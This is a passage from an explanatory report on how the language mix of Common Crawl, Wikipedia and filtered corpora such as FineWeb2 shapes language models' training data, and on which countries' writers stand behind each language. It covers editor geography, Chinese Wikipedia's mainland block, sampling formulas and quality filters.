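| German | 6.0% | 14.6 | 43.6 | 13.2 |
| Japanese | 5.7% | 13.9 | 21.1 | 9.0 |
| Chinese | 5.0% | 12.2 | 21.6 | 5.1 |
| Spanish | 4.7% | 11.3 | 29.6 | 14.3 |
| French | 4.6% | 11.2 | 38.4 | 14.0 |
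| Portuguese | 2.5% | 6.2 | 16.4 | 2.9 |
| Polish | 2.0% | 5.0 | 23.6 | 3.6 |
| Turkish | 1.3% | 3.3 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Indonesian | 1.1% | 2.7 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| Persian | 0.70% | 1.7 | 15.4 | 3.3 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 1.6 | 18.4 | 2.2 |
| Thai | 0.37% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Basque | 0.05% | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. If d is the difference between a language's two ranks and n is the number of languages, then

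ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

For pages and articles, the squared differences add up to 92, so ρ = 1 − 552/3,360, or 0.84. For pages and active accounts, it is 0.85. Across 28 of Burkert and colleagues' 30 languages (all but Tigrinya and Dzongkha), the correlation between pages and articles rises to 0.96. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the list runs from English down to Fijian, which has 0.0001% of pages, and almost any measure of text would rank English above Fijian.

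Ranks also don't show the proportions. English has almost seven times as many web pages as German but only 2.3 times as many Wikipedia articles. By article count, every other language in the table is larger relative to English on Wikipedia than on the web, by factors ranging from 1.5 for Japanese to nearly 12 for Arabic and 59 for Basque. Active accounts match the web much more closely. Relative to English, every language except Basque has a number of accounts within a factor of about 2.4 of its number of pages. The number of people who edit in a language is thus a better guide to its place in Common Crawl than the number of articles.

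### What the counts leave out

Common Crawl pages and Wikipedia articles vary widely in length, so word counts would make a fairer comparison. Word counts still wouldn't show how much text a model processes in each language, because models process tokens, and the number of tokens in a text depends on the language and the tokenizer. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's example of a Hindi text that took 90 tokens in an earlier model and 31 in GPT-4o, while English text shrank by a factor of only 1.1. Hindi's share of the same corpus, measured in tokens, would therefore be much lower for GPT-4o than for the earlier model.

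The language labels are also imperfect. Common Crawl's language shares come from a program called CLD2, which Burkert and colleagues think probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Language identification in general is less accurate on social media text and non-standard varieties.

Estimates of the web's own language mix also differ widely. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* cites a W3Techs survey that found English on 49.6% of websites. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that only about 20% of web pages are in English and 19% in Chinese. One reason for the gap is that a survey that records only a site's main language misses its other language versions. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. Its figures may well be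 closer to the truth about the web, but the mix in Common Crawl matters more for language models, because developers can train only on pages that someone has collected.

### Languages that rank higher on one side

For every 100 in English, Chinese has 12 web pages but only five active Wikipedia accounts, probably because mainland China blocks Wikipedia. Chinese-language clusters therefore reflect the interests of an unusual group of Chinese speakers, while Common Crawl includes at least some of what people on the mainland publish. Russian, Portuguese and Turkish also have less than half as many active accounts as you would expect from their number of web pages.

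Persian is the opposite case, with almost twice as many active accounts as its share of pages would suggest. Its editors seem unusually active compared with Persian-language web publishers. Arabic has 18 articles for every 100 in English but only about two active accounts for every 100 in English, so its high rank on Wikipedia comes more from the number of articles per editor than from the number of editors.

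A high ratio of articles to active accounts also helps to identify editions written largely by software. The English edition has 29 articles per active account, the German 95 and the Arabic about 250. Urdu has about 1,800 and now has more articles than Turkish, although Turkish has at least 3.7 times as many pages in Common Crawl. Waray, a Philippine language with about 3.6 million speakers, has some 16,000 articles per active account and more articles than Portuguese. None of the 30 languages Burkert and colleagues selected has an edition with such a high ratio, so their sample makes Wikipedia's language mix look more like the web's than it would across all editions.

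By Burkert and colleagues' figures, Basque has about 750,000 speakers and a Wikipedia edition of 512,000 articles, the work of a committed community. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but only about 51,000 articles and 0.01% of Common Crawl pages. Burkert and colleagues attribute its low web share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Much of what Filipinos write is therefore in the English part of a corpus, where a count by language doesn't separate it from other English text.

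### What developers do to the raw mix

Developers seldom train on Common Crawl's language mix unchanged. Several large open corpora now offer filtered text in many languages. FineWeb2, from the company Hugging Face, covers more than a thousand languages but leaves out English, which has its own corpus, FineWeb. The European project HPLT released a third version of its corpus in 2025, with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Anyone who combines these corpora has to decide how much of the mix should be English.

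Developers choose very different language mixes. About 59% of Common Crawl pages are in languages other than English. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. According to Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024), 8% of the training data was multilingual, and most of the rest was general knowledge, mathematics and code. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 (2025) on web text filtered for English. All three models drew heavily on crawled web pages, so the differences between them come mainly from their developers' choices.

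The datasets that people share are also mostly in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports that English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the total volume on Hugging Face's public platform, compared with 0.5% for Russian and 0.2% for Spanish. English has about ten times as many pages as Spanish in Common Crawl, but almost 290 times as much data on Hugging Face. The actual gap is smaller, because another 35% of the volume is in multilingual datasets, some of which include Russian and Spanish.

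When developers do want to help smaller languages, a common method is to sample them more often than their size would justify. If language i has n_i tokens, its share of the training mix is

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

Every language keeps its natural share when α = 1, and all languages get the same share when α = 0. Values in between raise small languages' shares without making them equal to those of large languages.

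Suppose a corpus is 99% English and 1% Basque. If α is 0.3, English gets a weight of 99^0.3, or about 3.97, and Basque gets 1^0.3, or 1, so Basque makes up 1/4.97, or about 20%, of the mix. XLM-R, one of the older multilingual models that Arora and colleagues tested for values, was trained with α = 0.3. mBERT was trained with α = 0.7, which would raise Basque only to about 4%.

Basque's 20% share comes from repeating the same text. If the training run is as long as the original corpus, the model is trained on every Basque text about 20 times, but on only about 81% of the English text, once. The writers of the Basque text then have much more influence on the model, and if many of them were Wikipedia editors, so do Wikipedia's choices of topic. The rule can make the shares more equal, but a larger n_i always gives a larger p_i, so the order of the languages and their rank correlation with Wikipedia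 do not change.

### How many times does a model read Wikipedia?

Developers can repeat a source as well as a language. If Wikipedia has n tokens, the whole training run has B, and the model reads Wikipedia e times, then Wikipedia's share of the run is

w = e × n / B

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) reports a training run of 300 billion tokens. The run went through about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia 3.4 times, which made Wikipedia roughly 3% of the mix, but it covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. About 93% of the words in the training data were English.

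Wikipedia made up 4.5% of the training mix for Meta's first LLaMA (2023), which trained on it about 2.5 times. The Wikipedia data covered 20 language editions, all in the Latin or Cyrillic script, so Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese were absent. Meta had also removed non-English pages from the Common Crawl text. Most of LLaMA's Spanish or Polish training text therefore probably came from Wikipedia, and the co-editing clusters were more likely to show up in that model than in most later ones.

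Wikipedia's share has since fallen sharply, as training corpora have grown much faster than Wikipedia. In Olmo 3's main pretraining mix, Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks account for about 2.5 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens, or 0.04%. To give Wikipedia the 3% share it had in GPT-3's training mix, the developers would have had to include that text about 70 times.

A low share of the training text can understate Wikipedia's influence, because many web pages copy or paraphrase its articles but are counted as web text. A source that appears mainly near the end of training could also affect the model more than its overall share suggests. *Apertus* describes a switch to a mix with the highest-quality sources after 13.5 of its 15 trillion training tokens, just as the training procedure began to make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model.

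Wikipedia's share of the training text is also likely to be larger in small languages. Basque has 59 times as many Wikipedia articles per web page as English. If Wikipedia made up 0.04% of the English text in a multilingual corpus, it would make up about 2.4% of the Basque text, assuming Basque articles are as long relative to web pages as English ones. That probably overstates their length. Even so, if the topics Wikipedia covers affect a model directly, the effect should be easier to find in Basque than in English.

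### What closed developers disclose

None of these calculations is possible for the most widely used models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kazemi and colleagues quote, says that most of the pretraining data was in English but gives no figure, so the share could be 55% or 95%. The leading closed developers usually name the kinds of material they train on, such as public web pages, licensed data and synthetic text, but they do not publish a breakdown by language or say how many times they train on Wikipedia.

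Outsiders can try to infer the language mix from models' performance, but the results conflict. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 open and closed models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (r = 0.86), although newer models had narrowed the gap between languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared performance in multi-turn tasks, mainly in the official languages of the European Union, with each language's word count in HPLT's corpus and FineWeb2. The correlation was strong for open-weight models (r = 0.78) but practically zero for the two commercial models in the study.

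The studies' different ranges of languages may explain part of the conflict. Burkert and colleagues include Fijian, Guarani and Dzongkha, while even the smallest official EU languages have institutions that publish in them. A commercial model might have enough text to do well in Maltese but too little for Fijian. Its developer might also have bought or generated text in small languages, or corrected the imbalance in post-training. In any of these cases, Common Crawl's mix would poorly represent the model's actual mix. Both studies also measure skill in a language, not knowledge of the countries where people speak it.

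### What remains of the clusters

Developers sort text by language and almost never by country. Training corpora therefore group countries by shared language, as the clusters do, but much more crudely. Karimi and colleagues' country map puts Spain and Mexico in different clusters, but a corpus combines their text as Spanish. The United States, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and Kenya are in four different clusters and all contribute to the English text, but the label "English" does not show how much comes from each.

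The language mix of a corpus can also separate countries that the map groups together. Nigeria and Senegal are both in the West African cluster, but most Nigerian web text is probably in English and most Senegalese text in French. A developer who keeps only English pages would include much of what Nigerians write but hardly anything by Senegalese authors. The same choice would split the large Middle East and North Africa cluster, which includes India, because India has much more English text than most of the other members.

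Shared language explained only a small part of the links between countries. The remaining links can influence the model only if people in the same cluster also write about the same things on the web outside Wikipedia.

No developer described here sets a quota for Catholic or Muslim text, so countries that share a religion share a pool of training text only if they also share a language. Indonesian and Arabic pages about Ramadan are in separate pools, and they can make a model treat Indonesia and Egypt alike only if it learns to connect similar content across languages. In very small languages, religion may also affect the corpus more directly, because a translation of the Bible can be one of the longest texts available. That text reflects the work of translators and missionaries at least as much as the interests of the people who speak the language today.

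The edition map has a different problem, because languages in the same cluster can have very different amounts of text. Spanish and Basque share a cluster, but Spanish has about 95 times as many pages in Common Crawl. With α = 0.3, the ratio would shrink to about four. Turkish, Persian, Arabic and Urdu also share a cluster, and Turkish has about twice as many pages as Arabic and several times as many as Urdu. Cluster membership is a poor predictor of how much text in a language a model is trained on. This helps in a statistical test, because a researcher can separate the effect of a shared cluster from the effect of similar quantities of text, but separating the effect of the cluster from that of the language is much harder.

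English is the hardest case for the edition map because Samoilenko and colleagues' algorithm did not assign it to a cluster, yet it makes up 41% of Common Crawl and nearly all the training text of a model like Olmo 3.

The country map is more promising here, partly because Karimi and colleagues sampled only topics with an article in English. This is a weakness of the map, but a model trained mostly on English text will also have little training data on topics that nobody has covered in English, so the map is based on roughly the right topics for such a model. Whether the map's clusters match what the model learns depends on how much of the English text about each country comes from people who live there.

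## Which countries stand behind the text in each language?

A text's language does not reliably show which country it comes from. The author of a Spanish page may live in Spain, Mexico or the United States, and an English page about Nigeria may come from London. If most people who write in a language live in one or two countries, a model may learn those countries' habits and opinions and apply them to everyone who speaks the language.

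### Who edits the English and Spanish editions

The Wikimedia Foundation sees every editor's IP address. According to *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020), the foundation keeps registered editors' addresses private but publishes monthly estimates of how many people in each country edit each edition. These estimates include the registered editors whom Karimi and colleagues had to leave out, but they don't show which articles people edited, so nobody can use them to draw a new map of clusters.

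In *How many people edit in your favorite language?*, Smallbones (2019) analysed the figures for September 2019. The Foundation gives each figure as a range of ten, such as 11–20, and the table below shows the lowest number in each range. To protect editors, the Foundation leaves out 30 countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Cuba. The last column divides the number of editors with 5–99 edits by the country's approximate population in 2019.

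| Edition | Country | Editors with 100+ edits in the month | Editors with 5–99 edits | The latter per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States | 1,881 | 25,401 | 77 |
| English | United Kingdom | 731 | 7,491 | 112 |
| English | India | 191 | 5,241 | 4 |
| English | Canada | 271 | 3,321 | 88 |
| English | Australia | 231 | 2,491 | 98 |
| English | Philippines | 81 | 1,021 | 9 |
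| Spanish | Spain | 211 | 3,881 | 83 |
| Spanish | Mexico | 71 | 1,471 | 12 |
| Spanish | Argentina | 101 | 1,421 | 32 |
| Spanish | Colombia | 41 | 851 | 17 |
| Spanish | Chile | 51 | 831 | 44 |

No country supplies most of the editors of the English or Spanish Wikipedia. About 59% of the English edition's editors with 5–99 edits were outside the United States, and about 65% of the Spanish edition's were outside Spain. But Spain had seven times as many editors per person as Mexico, which has the largest Spanish-speaking population.

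The abortion question shows how much this could matter. If editors in Spain, Mexico and Argentina had the same opinions as their compatriots in the Pew survey, about 40% of them would call abortion morally unacceptable when the countries are weighted by their number of editors with 5–99 edits. Weighting by population instead would raise the figure to about 51%. Editors are not a random sample of their compatriots, so the calculation shows only the effect of having so many editors in Spain.

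An older method gives a similar picture of the English edition. People edit more at some hours of the day than at others, so an edition's busiest hours are a clue to its editors' time zones. *Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012) explains how researchers use this clue. They take a standard daily pattern, s(t), from editions such as the German and Hungarian ones, whose editors mostly live in one region. They then look for the mix of regions that best reproduces the daily pattern of a global edition, A(t):

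A(t) ≈ Σ_r w_r s(t − τ_r)

Here w_r is the share of edits from region r, and τ_r is that region's time difference. By this method, North Americans made about half of the edits to the English edition. In the 2019 data, the United States and Canada had 46% of the English edition's editors with 5–99 edits and 49% of those with at least 100. It is reassuring that the two results are close, although the first counts edits and the second counts editors.

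*Circadian patterns of Wikipedia editorial activity* (2011) used the same approach to estimate that only about 45% of edits to the Persian edition came from Iran. It also compared its estimates with the locations of unregistered editors. The two mostly agreed for editions where unregistered editors made a fairly large share of the edits, but diverged where that share was small. This weakens the country map, which depends entirely on unregistered editors. The study also suggests that these editors are mostly readers who make small corrections, while committed registered editors write the main text.

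Many people who edit the English edition work mainly on other editions, so the fact that an article is in English is even less informative about its editors' nationality. *Understanding Editing Behaviors in Multilingual Wikipedia* (2015) found that 32.9% of the multilingual editors who contributed to the English edition worked mainly in English, while 49.9% of those who contributed to the German edition worked mainly in German.

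### Editors are not typical of their countries

Most editors are men. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of respondents to the Wikimedia Foundation's worldwide survey identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The share of women was slightly higher in the United States, at 16–18%.

The Wikimedia Foundation surveys editors every two years in 24 languages and sent out the latest round in April 2026, according to its *Community Insights 2026*. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps* mentions that many contributors are students. This makes editors' education hard to compare with the public's, because someone halfway through a degree counts as not having one.

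A national survey is designed to match the population by sex and age, but Wikipedia's editors are not selected to match it. Even if Mexicans wrote every word about Mexico, the text could differ from what a representative sample of Mexicans would say. This probably matters more for opinions than for facts such as the date of a festival.

### Where web pages come from

The Wikimedia Foundation records where Wikipedia's editors are. For other web pages, researchers usually have to guess the country from the server's location or the country code at the end of the address.

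Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, located the servers of 175,000 pages from C4, a collection of English text filtered from Common Crawl. The United States hosted 51.3% of them. For every 100 pages hosted in the United States, India hosted 3.4, the Philippines 0.1, Pakistan 0.06 and Nigeria 0.03 (about 27 pages in total), although each of these four countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

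Nigerians surely wrote more than 27 of those 175,000 pages. Dodge and colleagues warn that many websites rent space in foreign data centres, and large hosting companies keep copies in several countries so pages load faster. A Nigerian blog on an American server counts as American. The server figures probably exaggerate the American share of English text, though it's hard to say by how much.

Country codes have a different weakness, because websites don't always use their own country's code. An address ending in .mx is probably Mexican and one ending in .es is probably Spanish, but anyone can register a .com address. The Nigerian newspapers *Punch* and *Vanguard* both use .com, so a count of Nigeria's .ng addresses misses them. Companies all over the world also use Colombia's .co as a short alternative to .com. For years, a Dutch company gave away addresses under the codes of Mali, Gabon and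 the Central African Republic, and spammers used them heavily. Counting text by country code would have credited these three countries, where French is or was an official language, with a lot of text that came from elsewhere.

A publisher's location isn't enough to identify the country behind a text either. *El País* is based in Madrid but also has journalists in Mexico City, and publishes their work under the same .com address. The BBC, in London, runs a Spanish service mainly for Latin America. In French, the magazine *Jeune Afrique* covers Africa from Paris. In Arabic, Al Jazeera publishes from Qatar for readers from Morocco to Iraq. When a Mexican journalist writes for a Spanish newspaper, the journalist probably matters more for a model's knowledge of Mexico, but the newspaper's editors may matter just as much for the model's tone and choice of subjects.

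These problems make the country signal weaker for Spanish, Arabic and French, where it would be most useful, than for languages such as Polish or Japanese. Most people who write in Polish or Japanese live in one country, so the language label is already a fairly good guide to the writer's country.

### Articles about an edition's own culture

If it is hard to tell where an article's authors live, researchers can look at its subject instead. In *Wikipedia Cultural Diversity Dataset*, Miquel-Ribé and Laniado (2019) identify the articles in each edition about the places where people speak its language, and about the people, traditions and institutions of those places. They first tried the idea in a 2018 study of 40 editions, including the 30 largest at the time.

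For those 40 editions, the researchers began with a list of territories for each language. They counted an article as own-culture if its coordinates lay in one of the territories, or if its title named the territory, its people or the language. They then searched Wikipedia's categories for the same names and worked down through the subcategories. They kept an article found this way only if at least 15% of its links led to articles they had already accepted, and repeated this step as the accepted set grew.

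The link test was necessary because categories can lead far from the original subject. In the English edition, a category on American wars contains World War II, which leads to articles about the German army. The researchers therefore stopped after five levels of English categories. In samples they checked by hand, an average of 8.1% of the accepted articles should have been rejected, and 5.9% of the rejected articles should have been accepted. Among the large editions written mainly by hand, Serbian had the highest rate of wrong inclusions, at 23%, because its categories still used the label "Yugoslavia" and so included places outside Serbia.

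On average, own-culture articles made up almost a quarter of an edition. The Japanese edition had the highest share, at 49%, followed by English at 47%. The share was 28% in Spanish, 27% in Arabic and 11% in Persian. In Waray, where bots created most of the articles, it was 0.1%. Bots can make an edition large without adding much about the places where its readers live.

About half of the own-culture articles existed in no other language. On average, the English edition covered only about a third of another edition's own-culture topics.

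The later dataset covers about 300 editions, adds information from Wikidata, such as a person's birthplace or a film's country of origin, and uses a machine-learning classifier to decide uncertain cases. For Japanese, its agreement with human raters rose from 86–89% to 93–95%. But it still assigns articles to languages rather than countries. It links English to 90 territories, including former colonies where English is an official language, so articles about a Lagos market and a Texas rodeo both count as the English edition's own culture. The 47% figure therefore doesn't show how many of the articles are about Nigeria and how many are about the United States.

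An article's subject also doesn't show who wrote it. An editor in Madrid can write about Oaxaca, and the article will still count towards the Spanish-language edition's own culture. This may not harm a model's factual knowledge, but the article could describe Oaxaca from a visitor's perspective.

### How much material each country has

Wikidata links many of its entries to a country, so it can separate entries about Spain from entries about Mexico. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, used Wikidata to collect cultural training data for models that read both text and images. They selected entries linked to one of 42 countries or regions through any of 76 properties, such as place of birth, heritage status or the school a person attended. Each entry also needed a name or description in at least one of their 39 languages. The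 counts below include only entries with an image, and the last column uses approximate current populations.

| Country | Entries with an image | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 332,650 | 4,000 |
| Spain | 124,280 | 2,500 |
| Czechia | 110,384 | 10,000 |
| China | 38,435 | 27 |
| India | 29,574 | 20 |
| Mexico | 12,224 | 93 |
| Egypt | 3,920 | 33 |
| Nigeria | 2,519 | 11 |

Germany has 11 times as many entries as India, and about 200 times as many per person. The gap in total entries can be almost as large between countries that share a language. Spain has ten times as many as Mexico.

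These numbers measure how much has been documented about a country's culture, not how much culture it has. The requirement for an image favours places where volunteers photograph old buildings, and the properties favour things officials have already listed, such as monuments and schools. India's entries include many temples and villages, and China's include many railway stations and administrative districts. These could help a model recognise a temple, but they contain little about what people eat for breakfast or what they think about divorce.

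The counts are also an imperfect measure of Wikipedia coverage. Nyandwi and colleagues deliberately included obscure subjects, and in the countries they checked, most entries had no Wikipedia article. Developers can still use the entries' country labels to balance data by country. Nyandwi and colleagues did this with a sampling temperature of 4, which corresponds to α = 1/4 in the formula for raising small languages' shares. Applied to the number of entries, this temperature would reduce Germany's lead over India from 11:1 to less than 2:1. Most web pages have no reliable country label, so developers can't balance them this way.

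### China is missing from most of Chinese Wikipedia

China is the clearest case in which the language of a text suggests the wrong country. The government has blocked the Chinese edition of Wikipedia since 2015, and Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) reports that it extended the block to all of Wikipedia in 2019. Even before the block, between April 2010 and March 2011, only 17.7% of the Chinese edition's edits came from the mainland, while 37.8% came from Taiwan and 26.2% from Hong Kong. Taiwan and Hong Kong together had only about 2% as many people as the mainland.

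Fast Company Middle East, by contrast, describes mainland editors as the majority in 2014. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, or with 2013 reports that most active editors were in Hong Kong and Taiwan. By January 2021, these two places again supplied most of the editors.

Some people on the mainland, though probably few, get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a server abroad. GPPi's *China's VPN Crackdown* (2026) analyses leaked documents from a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, and estimates that a few per cent of the population use VPNs, not the third some observers had assumed. The estimate relies on data from the country's most closely watched region, so use elsewhere may be higher. Wikipedia also normally bars edits through VPNs, and its administrators have to exempt trusted users individually.

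VPNs distort the country figures as well. Someone in Shanghai who edits through a server in California appears to be in the United States. In Smallbones's data, at least 51 people listed as being in the United States made 100 or more edits to the Chinese edition in a month, compared with 11 for the Spanish one. Most of those editing the Chinese edition were probably members of the Chinese diaspora, but some may have been in mainland China.

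The few mainland editors who remained could still have considerable influence. Hong Kong Free Press describes an organised group of almost 300 mainland users. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven mainland editors over security concerns that included attempts to gain influence over elected positions. Former members of the group later used a copy of Chinese Wikipedia to start Qiuwen Baike, an encyclopedia where new editors normally need a mainland phone number.

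Chinese characters give a partial clue to an author's location. Writers in Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters, while those on the mainland and in Singapore use simplified ones. Vocabulary differs too. For example, pineapple is *boluo* on the mainland but *fengli* in Taiwan. But Wikipedia converts the script and some of the vocabulary to suit each reader, so a crawler could save a Taiwanese editor's article in a form that looks as if it came from the mainland.

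Most mainland text in a training corpus comes from other sites, including news media, forums and Baidu Baike, a commercial encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship. A large amount of mainland text never reaches an open corpus because people write it inside apps such as WeChat, where crawlers can't collect it. A Chinese corpus therefore contains at least two bodies of writing, by different people under different rules.

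Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, tested whether the choice between two such bodies of text affects what a program learns. They compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike with others trained on Chinese Wikipedia. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

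cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If a word is closer to favourable adjectives than to unfavourable ones, the program has learned a positive association with it.

Yang and Roberts found that "democracy" was closer to words such as "stability" in the embeddings from Wikipedia, and closer to "chaos" in those from Baidu Baike. They also found differences for freedom, equality, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. When programs used the embeddings to rate news headlines as positive or negative, the ratings depended partly on which encyclopedia the embeddings came from.

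Yang and Roberts connect these results with censorship and self-censorship. The two encyclopedias also differ in size, style and where their authors live, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship. But it shows that a program can learn opposite associations from two collections with the same language label. Modern language models are far more complex than word embeddings and usually train on many other sources, which may weaken the effect of either encyclopedia.

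The edition map has the same problem, because its cluster for Chinese reflects an edition written largely in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The country map's cluster for China uses edits from the mainland, but only from before China blocked Wikipedia.

### India writes much of its web text in English

Indians can edit Wikipedia freely, but they write much of their online text in English, even though only a small minority speak it as a first language. This helps explain why Hindi has so few pages in Common Crawl for a language with hundreds of millions of speakers.

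In September 2019, at least 5,241 editors in India made 5–99 edits to the English edition, more than in Canada or Australia. But for every 100 editors in that group, India had only about four who made 100 or more edits, compared with seven in the United States and ten in the United Kingdom. Indian editors therefore probably write a smaller share of English Wikipedia than their share of its editors.

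Indians who write in English are also more likely than other Indians to have been to university and to live in a city. A model could learn a great deal from them about Indian cricket, films and politics but much less about life in villages where few people write English. A national survey of values includes those villagers, so the model's answers may differ from the survey's because of which Indians wrote the text, even if the corpus contains plenty of Indian writing.

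Something similar happens in Africa. Miquel-Ribé, in *The sum of human knowledge?*, reports that own-culture articles make up an average of 11.1% of 39 African-language editions, less than half the average for the 40 editions in the earlier study. Afrikaans is the exception, at 23.9%. He attributes the low shares to the use of English or French in schools and government, which leaves many African languages used mainly in private life. A Nigerian who wants to write about a local festival may well choose the English edition, where more people will read it.

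The edition map is therefore the wrong place to look for local interests in India and Nigeria, because only the country map lists an Indian's edits to an English article under India.

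## How does quality control change what reaches the model?

A Wikipedia article and a blog post about the same festival go through different checks before a model is trained on either. Other volunteers can question the article, ask for sources or delete it. A developer's software keeps or discards the blog post, normally without anyone having read it. Both kinds of check affect which countries' writing ends up in the training data, so they can strengthen or weaken the link between the co-editing clusters and what the model learns.

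### Volunteers and filters

Wikipedia requires editors to rely on published sources so that readers can check what an article says. This makes it hard to write about customs that nobody has described in print, and some countries have far more newspapers and academic books than others. Volunteers review recent changes, and on the English edition a program called ClueBot NG helps them find vandalism. Administrators can delete articles and block people who break the rules.

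Quality control takes people, and the edition in Cebuano, a Philippine language with about 20 million speakers, has few for its size. It has 6.1 million articles and 245 active accounts, or about 25,000 articles per active account, compared with 29 in the English edition.

Web filters work without volunteers, measuring things like average word length, how often a page repeats itself and how many lines end with a punctuation mark. They don't check facts, so they can let through a fluent conspiracy theory and may reject a correct recipe written in short fragments.

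### From crawl to corpus

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) describe in *FineWeb2* how they built Hugging Face's corpus of non-English web text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots dating from 2013 to April 2024. They removed adult sites with a blocklist, extracted the text of each page, and then set aside the roughly 40% of documents that a classifier identified as English.

The next step is language identification. A program called GlotLID, which can recognise about 1,880 languages, gives each page a language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The pipeline removes pages below a threshold t, which depends on the median and standard deviation σ of the scores for that language:

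t = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − σ}}

If the median is 0.95 and σ is 0.10, the threshold is 0.85. This step removes gibberish and pages in the wrong language. For Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 worked best in the researchers' tests, and even that removed almost 65% of the pages. Some of the removed pages were probably written by people who mix Swahili with English, as many Kenyans do.

Next, the pipeline removes near-duplicates. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compares the sets of sequences, A and B, from two documents. Their similarity is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

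J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing billions of documents directly would take too long, so the pipeline uses a shortcut called MinHash. It computes 14 groups of eight short codes for each document, and any one code matches between two documents with probability J. The pipeline treats two documents as duplicates if all eight codes match in at least one group, which happens with probability

P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

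This is about 5% for J = 0.5, 77% for J = 0.75 and 99% for J = 0.85. The pipeline keeps one document from each set of duplicates and records how many there were.

Rule-based filters then remove lists, menus, boilerplate and other text that doesn't look like ordinary prose. For example, they remove documents with fewer than two of the language's most common words. The right cutoffs differ between languages, because Chinese words have fewer characters than German ones, so Penedo and colleagues trained 207 small models to compare ways of setting the cutoffs.

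Small languages need another step because a program that rarely mistakes one language for another can still fill a small corpus with errors. Suppose it mislabels one in 1,000 pages of a large language as a small, related language. If the large language has 10 million pages and the small one has 1,000, up to 10,000 pages in the wrong language will join the 1,000 that belong in the small corpus. Penedo and colleagues found that such errors sometimes made up more than 90% of a corpus. For about a third of the languages, they therefore removed documents that contained no words typical of the language, unless the web address suggested that the label was right.

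Finally, the pipeline repeats some documents. In French, the filters had removed unusually many pages with no copies and many of those with the most copies. Penedo and colleagues took these removals as a sign of low quality, so they repeated documents with a moderate number of copies up to ten times. If several websites have copied a Wikipedia article, its text may therefore appear several times in the training data.

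Models trained on the resulting corpus did better than those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages tested. But the tests measured skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't select tests for cultural alignment or measure bias. A filter could improve these scores and still remove much of what Kenyans write about daily life.

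### What earlier filters let through

Penedo and colleagues were trying to solve problems that had been common in older corpora. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers check samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five public datasets. Each corpus covered one language or language pair, and at least 15 had no usable text.

| Dataset | Source | Correct, counting each language equally | Correct, weighted by size |
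|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Common Crawl | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | Selected websites | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | Wikipedia | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | Common Crawl | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | Common Crawl | 72% | 93% |

The volunteers concentrated on small languages, so the figures don't describe the datasets as a whole. But the gap between the last two columns shows that the errors were mostly in small languages. WikiMatrix, which pairs sentences with their supposed translations, did worst. In 68% of its pairs the sentences didn't match, which is weak evidence about Wikipedia's articles themselves.

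In mC4, which Google used to train a multilingual model, 16% of the sampled lines were in the wrong language and 11% weren't language at all. Its developers had used the same 70% confidence threshold for every language. FineWeb2 addresses this problem with a separate threshold for each language, along with word lists. Penedo and colleagues had people check three small languages and found that the word lists had raised the share of correctly labelled documents by almost 30% for some of them.

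But better filters can't supply text that nobody has published. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 1,320 of them more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. In these languages, Wikipedia's editors may strongly influence a model even if its developers never add Wikipedia as a separate source.

### Wikipedia as the standard for other websites

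Wikipedia also affects which other web pages a model is trained on. For two groups of filters, Penedo and colleagues got the best results with cutoffs based on each language's Wikipedia. In one group, each cutoff is set to the value that would remove 10% of that Wikipedia's articles. In the other, it is set to the value that would remove the same share of articles as the English cutoff removes from English text.

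These cutoffs concern form, so they don't penalize a page about a Kenyan wedding for covering a subject that Wikipedia doesn't. They may penalize it if the writer uses short lines, as people often do in forums and chats. The cutoffs would therefore make a corpus more formal, but they wouldn't necessarily reproduce the topics in a co-editing cluster.

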